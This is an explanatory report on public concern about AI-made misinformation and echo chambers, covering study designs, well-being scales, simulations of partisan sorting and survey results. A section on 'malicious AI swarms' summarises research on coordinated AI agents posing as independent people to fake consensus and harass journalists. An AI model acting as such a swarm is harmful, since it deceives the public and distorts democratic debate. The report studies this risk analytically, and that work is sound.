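# Public attitudes toward AI-driven misinformation and echo chambers, and their effect on well-being

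## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI-driven misinformation is false or misleading information that people create or alter with artificial intelligence. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly see views they already hold and few opposing ones. People often combine the two into a single account of what has gone wrong online, in which social media platforms sort users into like-minded groups, AI fills those groups with falsehoods, people's lives get worse as a result, and platforms, politicians and sellers profit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the activist Eli Pariser were warning about like-minded groups online years before AI could generate a convincing video from a written prompt.

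The account contains four statements, and each can be true or false on its own:

1. Social media platforms sort people into echo chambers.
2. AI adds misinformation to what people see.
3. Echo chambers and AI-made misinformation lower people's well-being.
4. Some groups gain from this.

All four have supporters. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that many people think echo chambers explain a decline in democratic exchange. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) states that more people in Britain now encounter AI-made falsehoods than ever before. It adds that users can earn money by posting about trending topics with partisan appeal, whether or not they care about those topics. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) notes that young people in North America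 and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago, that social media use grew greatly over the same period, and that many people blame social media for the drop in happiness.

Evidence for any one of these statements does little to establish the rest. AI-generated fake videos could flood a platform even if its users regularly argued with people who disagreed with them. A creator could earn money from a fake hurricane video without harming anyone who watches it. Social media could be making young people unhappier mainly for reasons other than falsehood, for instance because they compare themselves with prettier or richer strangers.

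### Misinformation, AI-made content and exposure

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows that it is false. Disinformation is misinformation spread by people who do know. For example, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has corrected a claim that households will pay £300 for using too much electricity after 9pm. An aunt who forwards that claim to the family chat because she is worried about the bill is spreading misinformation, while someone who makes up the charge and posts it is spreading disinformation. The wording may be identical, and a researcher who sees only the post usually cannot tell what the sender knew, so "misinformation" is the safer term.

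Academic usage is often narrower. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe a broad consensus that "misinformation" means only falsehoods spread by people who believe them. Many academics also distinguish scams and clickbait, which people make for money, from disinformation with a political or social aim. In the broader sense, misinformation includes all of these.

Information can also be false to different degrees. In January 2026, a fake picture showed Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro being led away from a plane by his American captors. Maduro really was in US custody. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues class an item like this as only narrowly inaccurate, because someone who believed it would still have roughly the right idea of events.

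AI-made content is text, images, audio or video that someone has generated or altered, wholly or partly, with AI. In one British video, for example, an imitation of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announces a ban on carrying hot drinks in public. Real footage with a cloned voice added also counts. AI-made content can be accurate, such as a poster drawn by an image generator that advertises a bakery's real opening hours. It is not always certain whether something is AI-made. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues analysed 112 Full Fact articles that raised the possibility of AI, and only 33 of them stated without qualification that AI was involved.

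Perceived exposure is how much misinformation people say they have seen, while measured exposure is how much they saw according to browsing logs, audits of a platform or samples of its content. Perceived exposure can be higher than measured exposure if people count true stories from a newspaper they dislike as misinformation, or lower if they don't report fakes because they believed them.

### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

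*Biased perceptions of public opinion don't define echo chambers* (Cooper, Fahey and Jones, 2025) describes echo chambers as settings where people engage selectively with like-minded others and something shields them from opposing ideas. Both conditions must hold. Suppose most members of a neighbourhood Facebook group oppose a new housing development. The regulars shout down the few who favour it, those members leave, and everyone who remains agrees. For a member who hears about the development nowhere else, the group is an echo chamber on that subject. It isn't one for a member whose sister works for the developer and argues for the project, because that member still hears the other side.

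A filter bubble is an echo chamber that a platform's algorithm produces without the user choosing it. Suppose someone finishes two videos that oppose the development. The algorithm then ranks similar videos higher, the user watches some of them, and after a week the feed contains no videos in favour of the development.

Sunstein introduced the term "echo chamber" and Pariser coined "filter bubble", but researchers often use them interchangeably. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 129 studies, use "echo chamber" for both, partly because Sunstein's later work included algorithms in the description. The difference still matters because the popular claim blames platforms. If people build their own chambers by following friends and leaving arguments, changing the ranking algorithm may not expose them to other views. The effects of algorithms and users' choices are also hard to separate in practice,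 since a recommendation system learns from what its users choose.

Hartmann and colleagues use the term "echo chamber hypothesis" for the claim that echo chambers on social networks break the public into increasingly polarised groups. This claim is stronger than saying that echo chambers exist, because the members of the neighbourhood group could agree with each other for years without their opinions becoming more extreme.

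### How researchers measure well-being

In this report, well-being covers how people rate their lives, how they feel from day to day, and whether they have symptoms such as anxiety or depression. Each requires its own questions, and one can change without the others.

The best-known life evaluation is the Cantril Ladder, which the World Happiness Report uses to rank countries. Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst possible at 0, and to say where they stand now (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026, *International evidence on happiness and social media*). The polling company Gallup collects about 1,000 answers a year in a typical country.

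Mood questions cover a shorter period. Gallup asks for yes or no answers about three positive emotions (laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting) and three negative ones (worry, sadness and anger). Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, instead asked people how much of the time during the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". Helliwell and colleagues write that the events of the day explain emotions well, while life evaluations follow the circumstances of a life as a whole. Someone who has just spent an hour reading alarming posts may therefore report a bad day and still place their life on the seventh rung.

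Symptom scales come from medicine. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) lists seven problems, among them feeling nervous, being unable to stop worrying and having trouble relaxing. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) lists nine signs of depression, including little interest in doing things, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of being better off dead. For each item people say how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks: not at all (0 points), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). Adding up the points gives a total from 0 to 21 on the GAD-7 and from 0 to 27 on the PHQ-9. Higher scores are worse, the reverse of the ladder. Researchers commonly sort the totals into bands like these:

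| Severity of symptoms | GAD-7 score | PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | no separate band | 0 |
| Minimal | 0–4 | 1–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | no separate band | 15–19 |
| Severe | 15–21 | 20–27 |

A person who was nervous, worried and restless on several days, and had none of the other problems, would score 3 on the GAD-7, which is in the minimal band. A diagnosis requires a clinician and can't be made from either scale alone.

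Quality of life is a wider idea. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, places people's own evaluations and feelings alongside income, health, knowledge and skills, safety, environmental quality and social connections. The guide calls this wider idea "well-being". It calls the evaluations and feelings "subjective well-being", which also includes eudaimonia, the sense that one's life is worthwhile. A pensioner who loses savings to a fake investment video has a lower quality of life even if their ladder score does not fall.

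Whether a piece of misinformation counts as harmful can depend on the choice between the two ideas. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues define harm as objectively verifiable injury to the interests of a person, group or society, and they expressly exclude fleeting emotions such as fear or anger. By that definition, a fake video that frightened a million people for one evening and had no further consequence would be harmless, though a survey of their mood the next morning might well detect an effect.

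### How big is an effect?

Studies of well-being use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD). The SD measures how much people's scores differ on a scale. Where scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.5 SD shifts scores by half that distance, whether the scale runs to 10 or to 27.

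Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook before an election and found that participants' emotional state improved by 0.06 SD. If 100 people were lined up from the worst emotional state to the best, an improvement of that size would move the person in the middle past about two others, from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, assuming nobody else changed.

The same effect can be turned into points on a symptom scale by multiplying it by that scale's SD. On the GAD-7 the SD was 4.65 in a Czech survey by Moravec, Gavurova and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Disinformation, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in the Czech Population*, which gives

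0.06 × 4.65 ≈ 0.28,

or about 0.3 of a point on a scale of 21. Nobody can score 0.3 of a point, so the figure describes an average. It is what would result if 28 people in every 100 each moved a single answer down one step, say from "several days" to "not at all", and the other 72 stayed exactly as they were. It would also result if a handful of people got much better and everyone else stayed put, and the average alone cannot tell these cases apart.

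This conversion is only an illustration, since the Facebook study did not use the GAD-7. The percentile figure does not apply to that scale either, because it assumes a bell curve and anxiety scores cluster near zero. Allcott and colleagues calculate that the change, averaged across Facebook and Instagram and all three mood questions, was equivalent to 3.8 people in every 100 saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For comparison, they cite a review of 419 trials of psychological interventions, such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, which found an average benefit of 0.27 SD. Converted in the same way, that would be about 1.3 points on the GAD-7.

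The importance of a 0.06 SD effect depends partly on how many people it reaches. One person would probably not notice it, but a health ministry might care about it if it applied to a whole country. The size of an effect is also separate from how sure anyone can be of it, because a very large study can measure a tiny effect precisely and a small study can miss a big one.

### Samples, associations and randomised comparisons

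Much of what is known about public attitudes comes from surveys, which find respondents in two main ways. For a probability sample, researchers invite people at random, and every member of the population has a known probability of selection. Statisticians can then calculate the likely size of the error due to chance, although people who refuse to answer can still skew the result. An online quota panel draws on people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward. The polling company fills quotas until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region. Matching on these traits can't show whether people who join panels differ in other ways, such as worrying more about fake news than others of the same age and education. The Czech survey used this kind of panel, and Moravec and colleagues warn against treating their sample as a probability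 sample.

The other distinction is between association and cause. An association means that two things tend to occur together. For example, people who report seeing more misinformation may also report more anxiety. The misinformation may have made them anxious, or anxious people may spend longer reading about threats and notice more that looks suspicious. Something else, such as losing a job, may also have both made them anxious and given them more time online, where they saw more misinformation. Statistical adjustment can address only the alternatives that the survey measured.

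In a randomised comparison, chance decides who gets the treatment, such as a payment to leave Facebook or a warning label on a post. The two groups are then similar on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the treatment. This advantage over surveys matters in practice. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

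However, a randomised trial measures only the effect of the change it tests. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that a typical trial asks one person to give up social media for a few weeks while that person's friends keep using it. A teenager who deletes the app, for example, still goes to a school where everyone else has it. The popular claim is about a whole society that adopted social media and kept using it for years.

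## Why echo chambers and AI misinformation might lower well-being, and why they might not

A person can watch a fake video without being harmed by it. People who worry about echo chambers and AI-made misinformation have proposed several ways these could lower well-being. Some involve harm to people who believe a falsehood, while others involve harm to people who never believed it or never saw it.

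### The proposed routes to harm

AI misinformation can lower well-being most directly when someone acts on a false belief. In December 2025 Full Fact reported on a video in which an AI-made copy of a real public health expert recommended supplements to women going through the menopause. A viewer who believed it might have bought something useless or stopped a treatment that worked. In the same month a fake BBC article announced that Martin Lewis, a well-known British financial expert, had been arrested for promoting a cryptocurrency trading platform, and encouraged readers to use the platform. Some commenters seemed to intend to. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite an estimate that individuals in Britain lose nearly £1.3 billion a year to payment fraud and scams, though that figure includes scams that don't involve AI.

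Several conditions have to hold before a false belief does any damage. The item must give people a seriously wrong idea, the subject must be one where acting on that idea matters, enough people must believe it, and the believers must be able and willing to act. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied these tests in order to their 112 items, and 66 failed one of them:

- 17 were only narrowly inaccurate.
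- 19 concerned something inconsequential. Someone who believed a fake picture of Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, in a hospital bed might have sent him an unnecessary get-well card.
- 24 had too few believers. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage got more than 1.8 million views, but the people who commented overwhelmingly recognised it as a fake.
- 6 had believers who couldn't act or had no reason to. Most people who believed a fake video of Hurricane Melissa lived outside the storm's path.

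The other 46 passed every test, so the conditions for harm were present, but this does not mean that anyone traced a loss or injury to them.

Uncertainty could harm even people who believe nothing false. A parent who sees a video of smoke rising from their child's school may be frightened for twenty minutes before finding out that it is fake. Two studies are relevant here, though neither measured stress. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, an interview study of 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and Britain, reports that participants saw AI fakes partly as an old problem made cheaper and partly as something new, because the sound and pictures are so lifelike. In *On the same page?*, Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues (2026) surveyed 92 European academics, fact-checkers and journalists who work on disinformation. Ninety per cent agreed that AI-made disinformation will cause confusion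 about what is real, but most also agreed that it is part of the moral panics that new technologies set off.

Well-being might also fall because of conflict with family and neighbours. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a "social media prism", the sociologist Chris Bail's term, in which divisive posts spread further than mild ones and make politics look more extreme and hostile than it is. Someone who pictures the other party's voters as the angriest accounts in the feed may stop inviting a brother-in-law who votes that way. Researchers call such dislike of the other political side affective polarisation, and it can arise without anyone believing a false claim.

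Loss of trust in institutions affects well-being more slowly. In June 2025 almost 160,000 people on X viewed an AI-made image of British police officers kneeling in front of a group of Muslims. A viewer who concluded from images like this that the police take sides might not bother to report a burglary. Distrust can also extend to accurate advice. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research from 2020 which found that people who felt misled about Covid-19 were less likely to follow health guidance. When the public doubts everything, a guilty politician can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

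Finally, a fake can turn other people against the person it depicts. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, an AI-made image appeared to show Arsen Ostrovsky, a Jewish man injured in the attack, smiling while a woman painted blood on his face. The replies included antisemitic abuse, threats and accusations that he had staged his injuries. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that abuse on this scale could damage a person's health, but found no evidence that it had damaged Ostrovsky's.

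Echo chambers could strengthen most of these routes. In experiments, repetition made people more likely to believe a claim, and members of a group where everyone agrees may hear the same claim many times and never see it corrected. But a like-minded group can also be good for its members. *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don't Reflect Our Media Environment*, a Canadian policy paper, argues that the features people blame for polarisation also help them find particular communities and organise for social change. Meeting others with the same diagnosis may make a patient with a rare disease happier, even if the group is wrong about a drug.

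### How like-minded groups could form without a sophisticated algorithm

Larooij and Törnberg built a small artificial social network to see whether the familiar problems of social media would appear on a very simple platform. It had 500 users, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) made each user's decisions. Each user had a persona from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, with an age, income, education, religion, party and set of interests. The language model added details such as a job and hobbies.

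The simulation ran for 10,000 steps. At each step the program picked a random user, who could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something, or follow another user. The user's timeline held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers, with a preference for posts that many others had reposted. No rule steered users towards their own party.

The users sorted themselves by party anyway. The researchers measured this with the E–I index, which compares external ties (E), here follows across party lines, with internal ties (I), follows within a party:

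E–I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index is −1 if everyone follows only users in their own party and 0 if follows within and across parties are equally common. It averaged −0.84 across five runs, so about 92 of every 100 follows stayed within a party. The top 10% of users held roughly 75–80% of all followers. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

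Larooij and Törnberg attribute the sorting to a feedback loop between reposting and following. Users tend to repost what stirs their partisan feelings. Each repost exposes the original poster to the reposter's followers, who mostly share those feelings, and some of them follow the original poster. These new followers then see more posts of the same kind and repost them.

The researchers then tested six remedies, in more extreme forms than a real company would probably adopt, to see the most that each could achieve.

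| Change to the platform | Following within one's own party | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in time order, not by popularity | No reduction | Attention spread much more evenly, but partisan users gained a bigger advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Attention spread somewhat more evenly |
| Boost posts from the other party | Little change | Little change |
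| Boost posts that score well for empathy and reasoning | Fell slightly, to an index of −0.74 | Partisan users lost much of their advantage; attention became a little more concentrated |
| Hide repost and follower counts | Little change | Users reposted and followed somewhat more |
| Hide users' biographies | Little change | Little change |

The time-order version is the most relevant to the popular claim. The basic platform had a simple algorithm that showed popular posts to more strangers. When Larooij and Törnberg removed that rule, users still followed their own side. Even with the best remedy, about 87 of every 100 follows were within a party.

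It is unclear how far these results apply to people. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how Republicans and Democrats behave, and may produce a stereotype when asked to play one. Larooij and Törnberg got the same general patterns with two other language models, so a quirk of one model is a less likely explanation, but all three could share a bias. The simulated users also had no colleagues, no television and no reason to stop using the platform. Users who mostly followed their own side weren't necessarily in an echo chamber, because half of every timeline came from accounts the user did not follow. The simulation didn't measure misinformation or well-being.

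There is some evidence that simulated users can behave like real ones in simpler tasks. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation in which 13,835 simulated users reacted to real posts from X over 20 steps. Adding verified news to their feeds increased their engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study with people, and the increase was similar relative to the amount of news added. This supports using simulations to predict how people will react to a change in the feed, but it is much weaker evidence that simulated friendships and follower networks would grow as real ones do over years.

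### The case that AI changes the scale of the problem

The best argument that AI makes a large difference concerns fake people more than fake facts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of coordinated groups of AI agents, programs that can read, plan and post without a person directing each action. They define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to reactions, need little supervision and can work across several platforms.

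Earlier campaigns depended on human labour. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this only partly to technical limits, because the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But they argue that AI removes many of the limits on cost and speed that constrained such operations.

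The main danger Schroeder and colleagues describe is a false consensus. Suppose a mother asks a local parents' group about a vaccine, and fifteen accounts reply that it made their children ill. Each account has a different style and a history of ordinary posts about football practice and lost coats. Reports from fifteen independent parents would be worth considering, but if one operator runs all the accounts, they should count for no more than one opinion. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their views more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, so the replies could persuade her even if the claim is unremarkable and comes without a convincing fake photograph.

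Swarms could also make abuse easier. Thousands of apparently unconnected accounts might attack a journalist and adapt to what the journalist says. The journalist might give up public life before anyone established that the accounts were fake. Exposing the accounts wouldn't necessarily undo the damage, because people who learn that many accounts are artificial may begin to suspect real strangers, a result some operators might welcome.

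Much of this is a forecast. Deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) and invented news outlets appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but Schroeder and colleagues say harms from swarms are more likely where platforms reward coordinated messages and less likely if users move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the argument to Africa and compares Mali with Ethiopia, where armed conflict and constraints on the media may leave people with fewer reliable ways to check a claim. It describes future campaigns as combining human and AI effort, and considers how the shortage of training data in African languages may affect both attackers and defenders.

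### The case that attention and demand are scarce

Simon, Altay and Mercier made the best-known argument against alarm in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. They pointed out that falsehoods were already free and plentiful online, and that the average internet user consumed very little of them. Most of the consumption came from a small, active group who sought out misinformation because they distrusted institutions or held strong partisan views. Cheaper production would therefore matter only if many people wanted misinformation and couldn't find it, or if AI gave people more time to read.

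On quality, they argued that forgers could already use Photoshop but often didn't bother, because a cropped photograph or a false caption was good enough. AI could also improve reliable journalism. Because misleading content was so much rarer than reliable content, they estimated that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much to give it the advantage. On personalisation, they argued that AI made tailored messages cheaper to write but didn't lower the cost of getting them to the right person.

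Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after the predicted disaster had not happened in the 2023 and 2024 elections, and added evidence that mass persuasion is hard. In one experiment, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay also doubt that repetition works as well outside the laboratory, because its effect on belief disappears when people distrust the source. This is less reassuring about echo chambers, where the source may be a trusted friend.

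Some of the sceptics' premises have weakened since 2023, when they could say that fact-checkers struggled less with deepfakes than with crude edits and pictures taken out of context. At Full Fact, confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of all fact checks between January 2025 and March 2026, and would have made up about 8% a year earlier. Fact-checkers choose what to examine, so these figures may differ greatly from the share of AI content in what people see. Still, some of these fakes were widely viewed. Of the 112 items that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied, 22 had at least a million views, and one had more than 11 million.

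The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a 2026 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 24 publications with 33,801 participants. People in more recent studies rated AI-made text as more accurate and credible, while scepticism about fake images and video had grown. So the old claim that AI wouldn't make falsehoods more believable now looks weak for text, though it has held up better for pictures.

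The premises about personal contact were already weakening in 2025. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier had dismissed as "entirely speculative" the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then mislead them, and had noted that language models held no direct information about their users. Two years later, Simon and Altay devoted a section to human–AI relationships and reported that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini could remember users' preferences. They also accepted that conversations with language models can significantly change people's opinions, in some cases by talking them out of conspiracy theories, but argued that it was still difficult to get people into such conversations. A swarm that joins existing discussions would avoid some of that difficulty.

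People still have limited time, and more fakes may even send them back to sources they trust. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-made ones. Their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards, and after five months subscriber retention was 1.1% higher.

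The sceptics' case is also narrower than it may appear. Simon, Altay and Mercier rely mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media, and the later work is about elections. An advertisement that changes one mind in ten thousand is useless to most candidates, but a fake investment video with the same success rate could be very profitable. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues similarly argue that a boycott needs tens of thousands of believers to do damage, while a single believer carried out the "Pizzagate" shooting in the United States over an imaginary child abuse ring.

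### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can show how these arguments fit together. Suppose that a person sees 200 news items a week, that 2% of them are AI-made and false, that the person believes 34% of those, and that one such belief in 100 affects what the person does. Then the number of consequential false beliefs per year is

200 × 0.02 × 0.34 × 0.01 × 52 ≈ 0.7,

or about one every 17 months. The inputs, including the 34%, are assumptions chosen for illustration. Studies of false headlines in general can serve as a rough check on the belief figure, because Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, found only minimal differences in how people judged human-made and AI-made headlines.

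Because the sum is a product, doubling any input doubles the answer. The inputs differ in how wrong they could be. In one such study, *Information battleground* (2023), on a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average belief in false headlines ran from 0.29 for stories about the European Union to 0.44 for stories about Tanzania. Treating those averages as shares of items believed, and choosing wide ranges for the two other uncertain inputs, gives these results:

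| Input | Low value | Beliefs per year | High value | Beliefs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are AI-made and false | 0.2% | 0.07 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Share of those that the person believes | 29% | 0.6 | 44% | 0.9 |
| Share of beliefs that affect conduct | 1 in 1,000 | 0.07 | 1 in 10 | 7 |

The last input, the share of beliefs that lead to conduct, matters most because it is the hardest to estimate. It also depends on what counts as conduct. One belief in ten might be reasonable if a sharp remark at dinner counts, but one in a thousand could be far too high if only losing savings or abandoning a medicine counts. The calculation gives the remark, the get-well card to Rishi Sunak, the lost savings and the abandoned medicine the same weight.

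A small average can also add up to many cases. In a country of 50 million adults, 0.7 per person is about 35 million consequential beliefs a year, probably spread very unevenly. If 5 people in every 100 saw 80% of the AI-made falsehoods, each of the five would have about 11 such beliefs a year and each of the others about 0.15. The five might also be more credulous, since the heaviest consumers of misinformation tend to be people who want to believe it. If they believed 60% of what they saw, their figure would rise to about 20 each, and the average for all 100 people to about 1.1. Multiplying averages does not show the uneven spread or this higher average.

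The sum also leaves out true stories that people wrongly reject. If the other 196 items each week are true, and fear of fakes led someone to reject 1% of them, they would reject about two true stories a week, more than the 1.4 false ones they believe. Simon and Altay cite a pooled analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. They add that researchers have not yet properly documented a rise in scepticism because of AI.

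The calculation also leaves out distress. Readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung received a warning, not a false story to believe, and their concern about misinformation still rose by 0.3 SD. Such concern is not the same as anxiety, but a person could feel a lot of it and score zero in the calculation. Someone who dislikes what a platform has become but stays because their friends are there could also score zero. The abuse Arsen Ostrovsky received would add nothing to his total, because he knew that the picture of him was fake.

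## Surveys of public concern

Concern about fake content online is widespread and, in many countries, growing. The largest recent survey is *Digital news report 2026* (2026) by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, with almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets (mostly countries). Across all markets, 62% agreed that, thinking about online news, they were concerned about what is real and what is fake on the internet, up 4 percentage points from 2025.

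### How many people are worried

Concern rose by at least 4 points in every Western European market. In Spain it reached 74%, up 5 points from 2025 and 12 from 2022, as The Olive Press reported in *Three in four people in Spain now doubt the truth* (2026). In the United States it was 65%, according to *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach*, a summary of the survey by the market research company EMARKETER.

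Some simple arithmetic shows how much weight a rise of 4 points can bear. With 100,000 people in 48 markets, a typical market has about 2,100 respondents. If they were a random sample, the margin of error for one year's figure would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,100) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2 points either way. The margin for a change between two years is larger by a factor of √2, which makes it about 3 points. A 4-point rise in a single country is therefore only slightly more than chance could produce, and the real uncertainty is probably greater, because the polling company YouGov questioned people online and did not draw them at random. But chance would hardly push every Western European market upwards in the same year. Either opinion really changed or something altered the survey everywhere at once.

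The statement respondents agreed with doesn't mention AI, so they might have been thinking of an AI-made war video, a doctored photograph or a newspaper they consider dishonest. AI is a plausible cause of the rise, because fakes were getting better and easier to make at the time, but the 62% doesn't measure how many people worry about AI.

AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 American adults for *State of the Facts 2026* between 29 July and 10 August 2026. The respondents came from a probability-based panel, which gives the margin of error a firmer basis than a panel of volunteers would. When asked about AI's future impact on how they get information, 47% were more concerned than excited, 11% were more excited than concerned, and 42% took neither side.

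The margin of error was 4.1 points, so the true share of concerned adults could be as low as 43% or just over half. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 3.0 points. The survey's margin is larger because some kinds of people answer surveys less often than others, and giving their answers extra weight makes the result less precise. Concern leads excitement by 36 points, which is too wide a gap for the margin of error to change which group is larger.

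Many of the same people also expect AI to be useful. In the AP-NORC survey, 46% thought it would make complicated information or problems easier to understand. Only 22% thought AI would make it easier to know what information about the government is true, and 35% thought it would make false information harder to correct. These expectations are consistent, since someone might use a chatbot to understand a pension statement and still dread what the same technology will do to the next election.

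Concern about AI and elections was already high in 2023. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, surveyed 1,000 Americans that August, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. They asked how concerned people were that someone might use AI to spread misinformation in the 2024 presidential election. The answers were:

- very concerned: 44.6%
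- somewhat concerned: 38.8%
- not concerned at all: 9.5%
- don't know or not sure: 7.1%

The first two add up to 83.4%. AP-NORC asked people to weigh concern against excitement and Yan and colleagues didn't, so the difference between this figure and the 47% from 2026 doesn't show that Americans have become less concerned.

The University of South Carolina has tracked opinion by repeating a question about misinformation across four waves of a national survey on AI, most recently in December 2025. Over that period, a growing share of American adults said that AI was more likely to increase misinformation than to reduce it, while fewer gave a neutral answer. Most of those who expected an increase said AI would increase misinformation "somewhat" rather than significantly. The researchers describe the mood as a "low-grade but persistent sense of unease".

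Around the American midterm elections of November 2026, a national survey for the AAPC Foundation found that voters were uncomfortable with the most public-facing uses of AI in politics (Greenwood, 2026). Voters polled in Connecticut were concerned about AI-altered political content (Roman, 2026). In a third poll, 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026).

However, voters already had trouble telling what was true before AI. AP-NORC found that 43% had difficulty telling whether candidates' statements were true, and 37% had difficulty telling whether the information they came across was true. About half thought that campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts (47% for the Democratic Party's messages and 53% for the Republican Party's). Voters who already expect candidates to say false things may feel unsure what to believe even without deepfakes.

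### How much people trust each source

Low trust goes along with high concern. The Reuters Institute found that 37% of people trust news overall, the lowest figure since it began measuring in 2015. For news on social media it was 22%, and for answers from AI chatbots 20%. American surveys give very different figures for AI, depending on the question:

| What people judged | Survey | Answer | Share |
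|---|---|---|---|
| News overall | Reuters Institute, 48 markets | Trust it | 37% |
| News on social media | Reuters Institute, 48 markets | Trust it | 22% |
| Answers from AI chatbots | Reuters Institute, 48 markets | Trust them | 20% |
| AI tools | USC, United States | High or very high confidence | 34% |
| Information from AI, chatbots or search results | AP-NORC, United States | Extremely or very confident that it is reliable and factual | 9% |
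| Federal government information on health care | AP-NORC, United States | A great deal or quite a bit of trust | 16% |
| Federal government information on elections and politics | AP-NORC, United States | A great deal or quite a bit of trust | 13% |

The difference in the questions is a more likely explanation for the drop from 34% in December 2025 to 9% in August 2026 than a real fall in American confidence in AI. USC asked about confidence in AI tools alongside confidence in institutions such as the press, universities and political parties. A person could have high confidence in a tool because it writes good emails. AP-NORC asked whether the information is reliable and factual, which is a much stricter test. Someone who has caught a chatbot making something up would probably say no for that reason alone.

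In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, nearly 60% of which used surveys. They complain that researchers often use "trust", "attitude", "perception" and "acceptance" interchangeably. They use "acceptance" for a willingness to use AI, "attitude" for a favourable or unfavourable view of it, and "perception" for what people think it does. "Trust" is by far the most common term, appearing more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers are specifically about trust.

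The distinction between trust and use matters especially for social media. According to the Reuters Institute, social media and video networks have overtaken both television news and news organisations' own websites and apps as the most widely used way of getting news, yet only 22% trust the news they find there. EMARKETER's explanation is that convenience outweighs worry for most consumers. People may instead be checking what they read against other sources, or they may be confident that they can spot fakes and worry only about other people being fooled.

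Americans have also lost trust in sources that have little to do with AI. According to AP-NORC, the share of US adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% to 16% between 2024 and 2026. The share fell from 22% to 13% for elections and politics, and from 25% to 15% for jobs and unemployment. AI may have contributed, but so may a change of president or dissatisfaction with the economy, and the figures do not separate these causes. The decline leaves people who doubt a video with fewer official sources they trust to check it.

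### Who worries more

Concern varies considerably between countries, and in some, including Nigeria and Kenya, it exceeds the American 65%. The Reuters Institute warns, however, that four of its samples, from Africa and India, are not national. A survey that mainly reaches people who are online and comfortable answering in English may reflect the views of an urban, educated minority. If these people spend more time on social media than their compatriots, they could be more worried or more confident. Rankings with African countries at the top are therefore weaker evidence than the rise in concern within Western Europe, where each country is compared with its own past.

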